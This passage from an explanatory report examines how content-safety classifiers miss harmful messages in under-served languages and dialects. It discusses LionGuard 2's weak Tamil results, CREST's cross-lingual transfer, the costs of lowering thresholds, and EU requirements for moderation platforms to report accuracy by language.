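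Suppose a classifier misses 3 of 12 emergencies reported in a small language. If we start by treating every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the 95% interval for the classifier's miss rate runs from 9% to 54%. A different starting assumption would change the interval noticeably, so evaluators should state which one they used. Evaluators could narrow the interval by collecting reports of emergencies over several years, provided neither the classifier nor the way people write has changed much.

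No statistical method can make 12 messages from a community as informative as 200. Evaluators can still publish the uncertainty interval, measure how much of the community's vocabulary the classifier recognises, and ask community members which messages went unanswered.

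## What reduces the misses, and at what cost?

Each of the main remedies for missed danger works on a different cause and has its own side effects.

| Remedy | How it can reduce misses | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Longer word list | The classifier matches more expressions | It flags more harmless uses of the same words |
| Local training data | The model learns how people in the community write | Developers have to collect and label people's messages |
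| Transfer from other languages | The model applies what it learned in one language to others | Errors are hard to notice where nobody has written local tests |
| Translation or script conversion | The classifier receives text of a kind it handles well | It costs more, and a mistranslation can hide the danger |
| Reviewers who speak the language | People judge the messages that the classifier is unsure about | Decisions take longer, and staff read private messages |

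### Longer word lists

Adding words to a list is quick, and staff can see exactly what changed. But many words also have harmless uses. In the English test by Sabadin and colleagues, the longer list caught more implicit hate but flagged so many more harmless sentences that balanced accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.42. Lists work best for words like "dropsy", which would cause few false alarms because hardly anyone uses it except for the illness.

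Someone also has to maintain the list. The open consumer health vocabulary fell out of date, while Noora Health's clinicians have kept adding rules to their triage system, perhaps because the nurses use it every day.

None of the studies described here measures whether a list of phrases maintained by a language community reduces a classifier's misses. Such a list would probably be easier to share than training data, since a phrase like "short-winded" on its own reveals nothing about the patient who wrote it. But in a small community, a rare phrase could identify someone, so the maintainers would need to check entries before publishing them.

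### Local training data in Singapore

Many Singaporeans speak Singlish, a colloquial English that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil words. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, describe a classifier that GovTech, the government's technology agency, built for local speech. It has two parts:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even in different languages. GovTech uses this model without retraining it.
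2. A small network learns which patterns of numbers indicate harm. It gives separate scores for six kinds of harm, including self-harm, violence and insults, and an overall score for "unsafe".

The network has 0.85 million parameters and trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor. In a pilot, the researchers also retrained Llama Guard 3, which took 16 hours on a specialised chip. Llama Guard 3 scored four points higher on a Singlish benchmark and about one point lower on GovTech's own test set.

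LionGuard 2's training set contains 26,207 texts, 78% of them comments from Singaporean forums. The researchers chose three language models whose labels agreed best with those of six people, used them to label the texts, and discarded any text whose labels differed. Discarding these texts improved the scores, but it may also have removed local expressions that only some of the models recognised.

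The local comments improved the classifier most. The classifier had an average F1 score of 80.3 when trained on them alone, compared with 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Using both raised the score to 81.5.

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with seven other systems, including its predecessor and commercial tools from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It had the highest F1 score on all ten benchmarks in Singlish, Chinese or Malay, two of the four in general English, and none of the three in Tamil. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, a set of Singaporean test sentences, it scored 88.1, and the next best system scored 69.6. Random spelling and punctuation errors lowered its score by 1.5 points and the score of OpenAI's moderation tool by almost 12.

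LionGuard 2's lead did not extend to self-harm, where it scored 58.9 on RabakBench against the OpenAI tool's 61.4, or to violence, where it scored 40.0 against 57.7. The four researchers who built LionGuard 2 also built RabakBench, so the benchmark may reflect their view of what counts as harm.

### Why Tamil stayed weak

LionGuard 2's training data contains Chinese, Malay and Tamil only where people mixed them into Singlish. The embedding model largely made up for this in Chinese and Malay, but not in Tamil.

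When the researchers added machine-translated training examples, the problem got worse. A version trained only on Singlish had an F1 score of 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil sentences, and adding Malay and Tamil translations lowered it to 23.1. After reading some of the translations, which GPT-4o-mini produced, the researchers suspected that they had softened insults or got their context wrong. If a translated sentence is no longer insulting but is still labelled "unsafe", the classifier learns to flag harmless Tamil. A better translation model might give better results.

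Native speakers also wrote 391 deliberately difficult test messages. The table shows the share that each system classified correctly. The last row shows the share that would be correct if every message were flagged, calculated from the numbers of safe and unsafe messages.

| System | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 85.5% | 79.5% | 40.7% | 70.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 81.2% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 72.6% |
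| Model Armor (Google) | 59.8% | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44.4% | 53.6% | 57.4% | 51.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 53.8% | 39.8% | 36.1% | 43.0% |
| Flagging everything | 83.8% | 83.7% | 66.7% | 79.0% |

LionGuard 2 misclassified 64 of the 108 Tamil messages. Only 36 of the 108 were harmless, so it missed at least 28 of the 72 unsafe ones, or 39%. Flagging every message scores well only because most of them were unsafe.

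GovTech uses LionGuard 2 on AI Guardian, a platform where developers of government services can check users' messages and chatbots' replies. Tan and colleagues recommend adding human oversight where mistakes would be serious. The Tamil results suggest that services with many Tamil-speaking users need this oversight most.

Over-flagging is harder to assess because the paper mostly reports F1. For about 10% of RabakBench's Singlish sentences, the overall score flagged the sentence but none of the six specific scores did. On BeaverTails, a general English benchmark, this happened in 4% of cases. The researchers call these disagreements conservative, but some could be false alarms.

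The design also depends on OpenAI's embedding model. With five other embedding models, F1 on the Singlish sentences was between 45 and 64. If OpenAI changes its model, GovTech might have to retrain the classifier. GovTech has kept the full training data private for reasons of user privacy and copyright, so outsiders can't check which local expressions it contains.

### Training in 13 languages to cover 100

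Most under-served languages have nothing like 20,000 labelled local comments. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tested whether a guard model can learn to recognise harm in a few languages and apply this to others. They work for Repello AI, an AI security company, and built their model as follows:

1. They machine-translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages.
2. They ran the translations through XLM-R, a language model trained on text in those languages, and averaged its internal representations for each language.
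3. A program sorted the languages into eight clusters with similar averages. One cluster, for example, contains Hindi, Tamil, Marathi, Sinhala and other South Asian languages.
4. They chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each cluster. The 13 languages were Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese.
5. They translated about 30,000 English safety examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R to label them safe or unsafe.

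They then tested the model on translations of six English benchmarks into 11 languages that it had not seen in safety training. The larger version's average F1 score was 84.7 in these languages, compared with 86.3 in English. Icelandic scored lowest, at 82.6, perhaps because the tokeniser splits its long, complex words into many pieces.

These averages overstate how well protection carries over. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongReject, contain only harmful requests, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The same program would score 66.7 on JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

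| Language | Average of six benchmarks (F1) | JBB-Behaviors (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| English (used in training) | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |

On average, the Thai score was less than two points below the English score, but on the balanced benchmark it was almost ten points below and barely better than the score from flagging everything.

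Training on a related language mattered less than CREST's design implies. In six languages from the South Asian cluster, a model trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained only on Chinese scored 82.7. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese model led by less than a point. Training on both languages gave the best results in both clusters. Most of the transfer between languages may therefore come from XLM-R's pretraining on many languages. Comparing CREST with a model trained on 13 randomly chosen languages would show how much choosing them by cluster helps.

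Bansal and Mishra also found that a model trained on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, about the same as one trained on Sindhi (85.6). But the Sindhi training and test sentences were both machine translations, so this result does not show that Sindhi speakers' own messages would be of little use.

CREST did worse on text collected with local cultures in mind. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, its larger version scored 56.8 and its smaller one 69.4, while DuoGuard, another small guard model, scored 76.6. CREST did better on IndicSafe, a safety dataset in Indian languages, where it scored 81.8. Transfer seems useful for requests that people phrase similarly everywhere, but it isn't reliable for danger expressed in local ways.

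### Translating the message or asking a person

A service can also translate incoming messages and leave the classifier unchanged. This worked fairly well for romanised health messages in India and for calls to Lebanon's suicide helpline. GovTech's poor results with Tamil are consistent with this, because GovTech trained a classifier on unreliable translated examples, whereas the health services translated messages into a language their models already handled well.

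A service could check both the original message and its translation, in case the translation loses a local expression, and flag the message if either version looks dangerous. This would catch at least as much danger as either check alone, but it would also produce the false alarms of both. If each check flagged a different 5% of harmless messages, the service would flag 10% of them.

For under-served languages, Sabadin and colleagues advise platforms to send uncertain messages to reviewers who speak the language instead of acting on them automatically. At one minute per message, 500 uncertain messages a day would take more than eight hours to review. Reviewers would still not see threats that the classifier confidently labels harmless, so the researchers warn platforms not to treat a lack of alerts in these languages as evidence that nothing harmful happened. Checking a random sample of unflagged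 messages would reveal some of these misses, but it would also expose more private conversations to staff.

### Five more caught, 200 more flagged

Lowering the threshold is the easiest way to reduce misses because it needs no new data. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
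| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 25 | 500 |

The lower threshold reduces the miss rate from 30% to 25% and raises the false-positive rate from 3% to 5%. It catches five more harmful messages and flags 200 more harmless ones, or 40 for each extra catch. The change is worthwhile only if missing a harmful message is more than 40 times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

That depends on what happens after the classifier flags a message. If a nurse spends a minute on each flagged message, the service finds five more emergencies for a little over three hours of work, which most people would consider worthwhile. If a platform automatically deletes flagged posts, 200 people lose harmless posts so that it can remove five insults. If the nurses have time for only 400 flagged messages, the extra false alarms could delay help for emergencies that the classifier had already caught.

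The new false alarms can also fall mostly on one group while the new catches mostly help another. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 messages are in a dialect, and these include 150 of the 200 new false alarms but only one of the five new catches. The false-positive rate then rises by about 15 percentage points for dialect speakers and by less than one point for everyone else.

The developers might respond by raising the threshold for the dialect again. This would remove the false alarms but could cause the classifier to miss more danger. If they then reported fewer false alarms in the dialect and fewer misses in standard English, both figures would be true, but readers would not learn that dialect speakers had lost protection. Sabadin and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat a fix for false alarms in one community as unfinished until they have measured its effect on misses in the same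 community, and vice versa.

A new threshold only trades one error for the other, but better training data can reduce both, as it did for TWGuard in Taiwan.

### Do companies have to report accuracy by language?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the format for these reports. Every six months, platforms must publish the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system. They must also state how many moderators they have for each language, counting only those with at least upper-intermediate (B2) proficiency in it.

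*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows eight platforms' overall results and how they broke down their figures.

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% |
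| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | By country | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | By country | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 93% |

Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. Elsewhere, the paper says LinkedIn also reported by country, so its entry is uncertain. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language because Belgium's, for example, would combine Dutch, French and German.

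Facebook's systems were almost 100% accurate but missed 48% of the harmful content. YouTube's recall was only 0.15%, so low that YouTube may have defined recall differently from the other companies. The instructions are ambiguous because they specify accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the harmful content that a platform did not remove.

The reporting duty also covers only official EU languages, so platforms do not have to report on Arabic, Turkish or Tamil, although many people in the EU speak them. Platforms don't have to report on dialects either. They generally count a mixed-language post under the main language of the harmful part, so the reports don't show how well their systems handle such posts. Reporting the false-positive rate is optional. The form has no separate field for the number of posts tested, so readers often can't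 tell whether a difference between languages is larger than chance would produce.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that regulators require these assessments to report performance by language. Their recommendation does not show whether other parts of the Act already require such figures. They recommend the same for risk assessments in the EU, where a separate rule already requires transparency reports to give accuracy by language.
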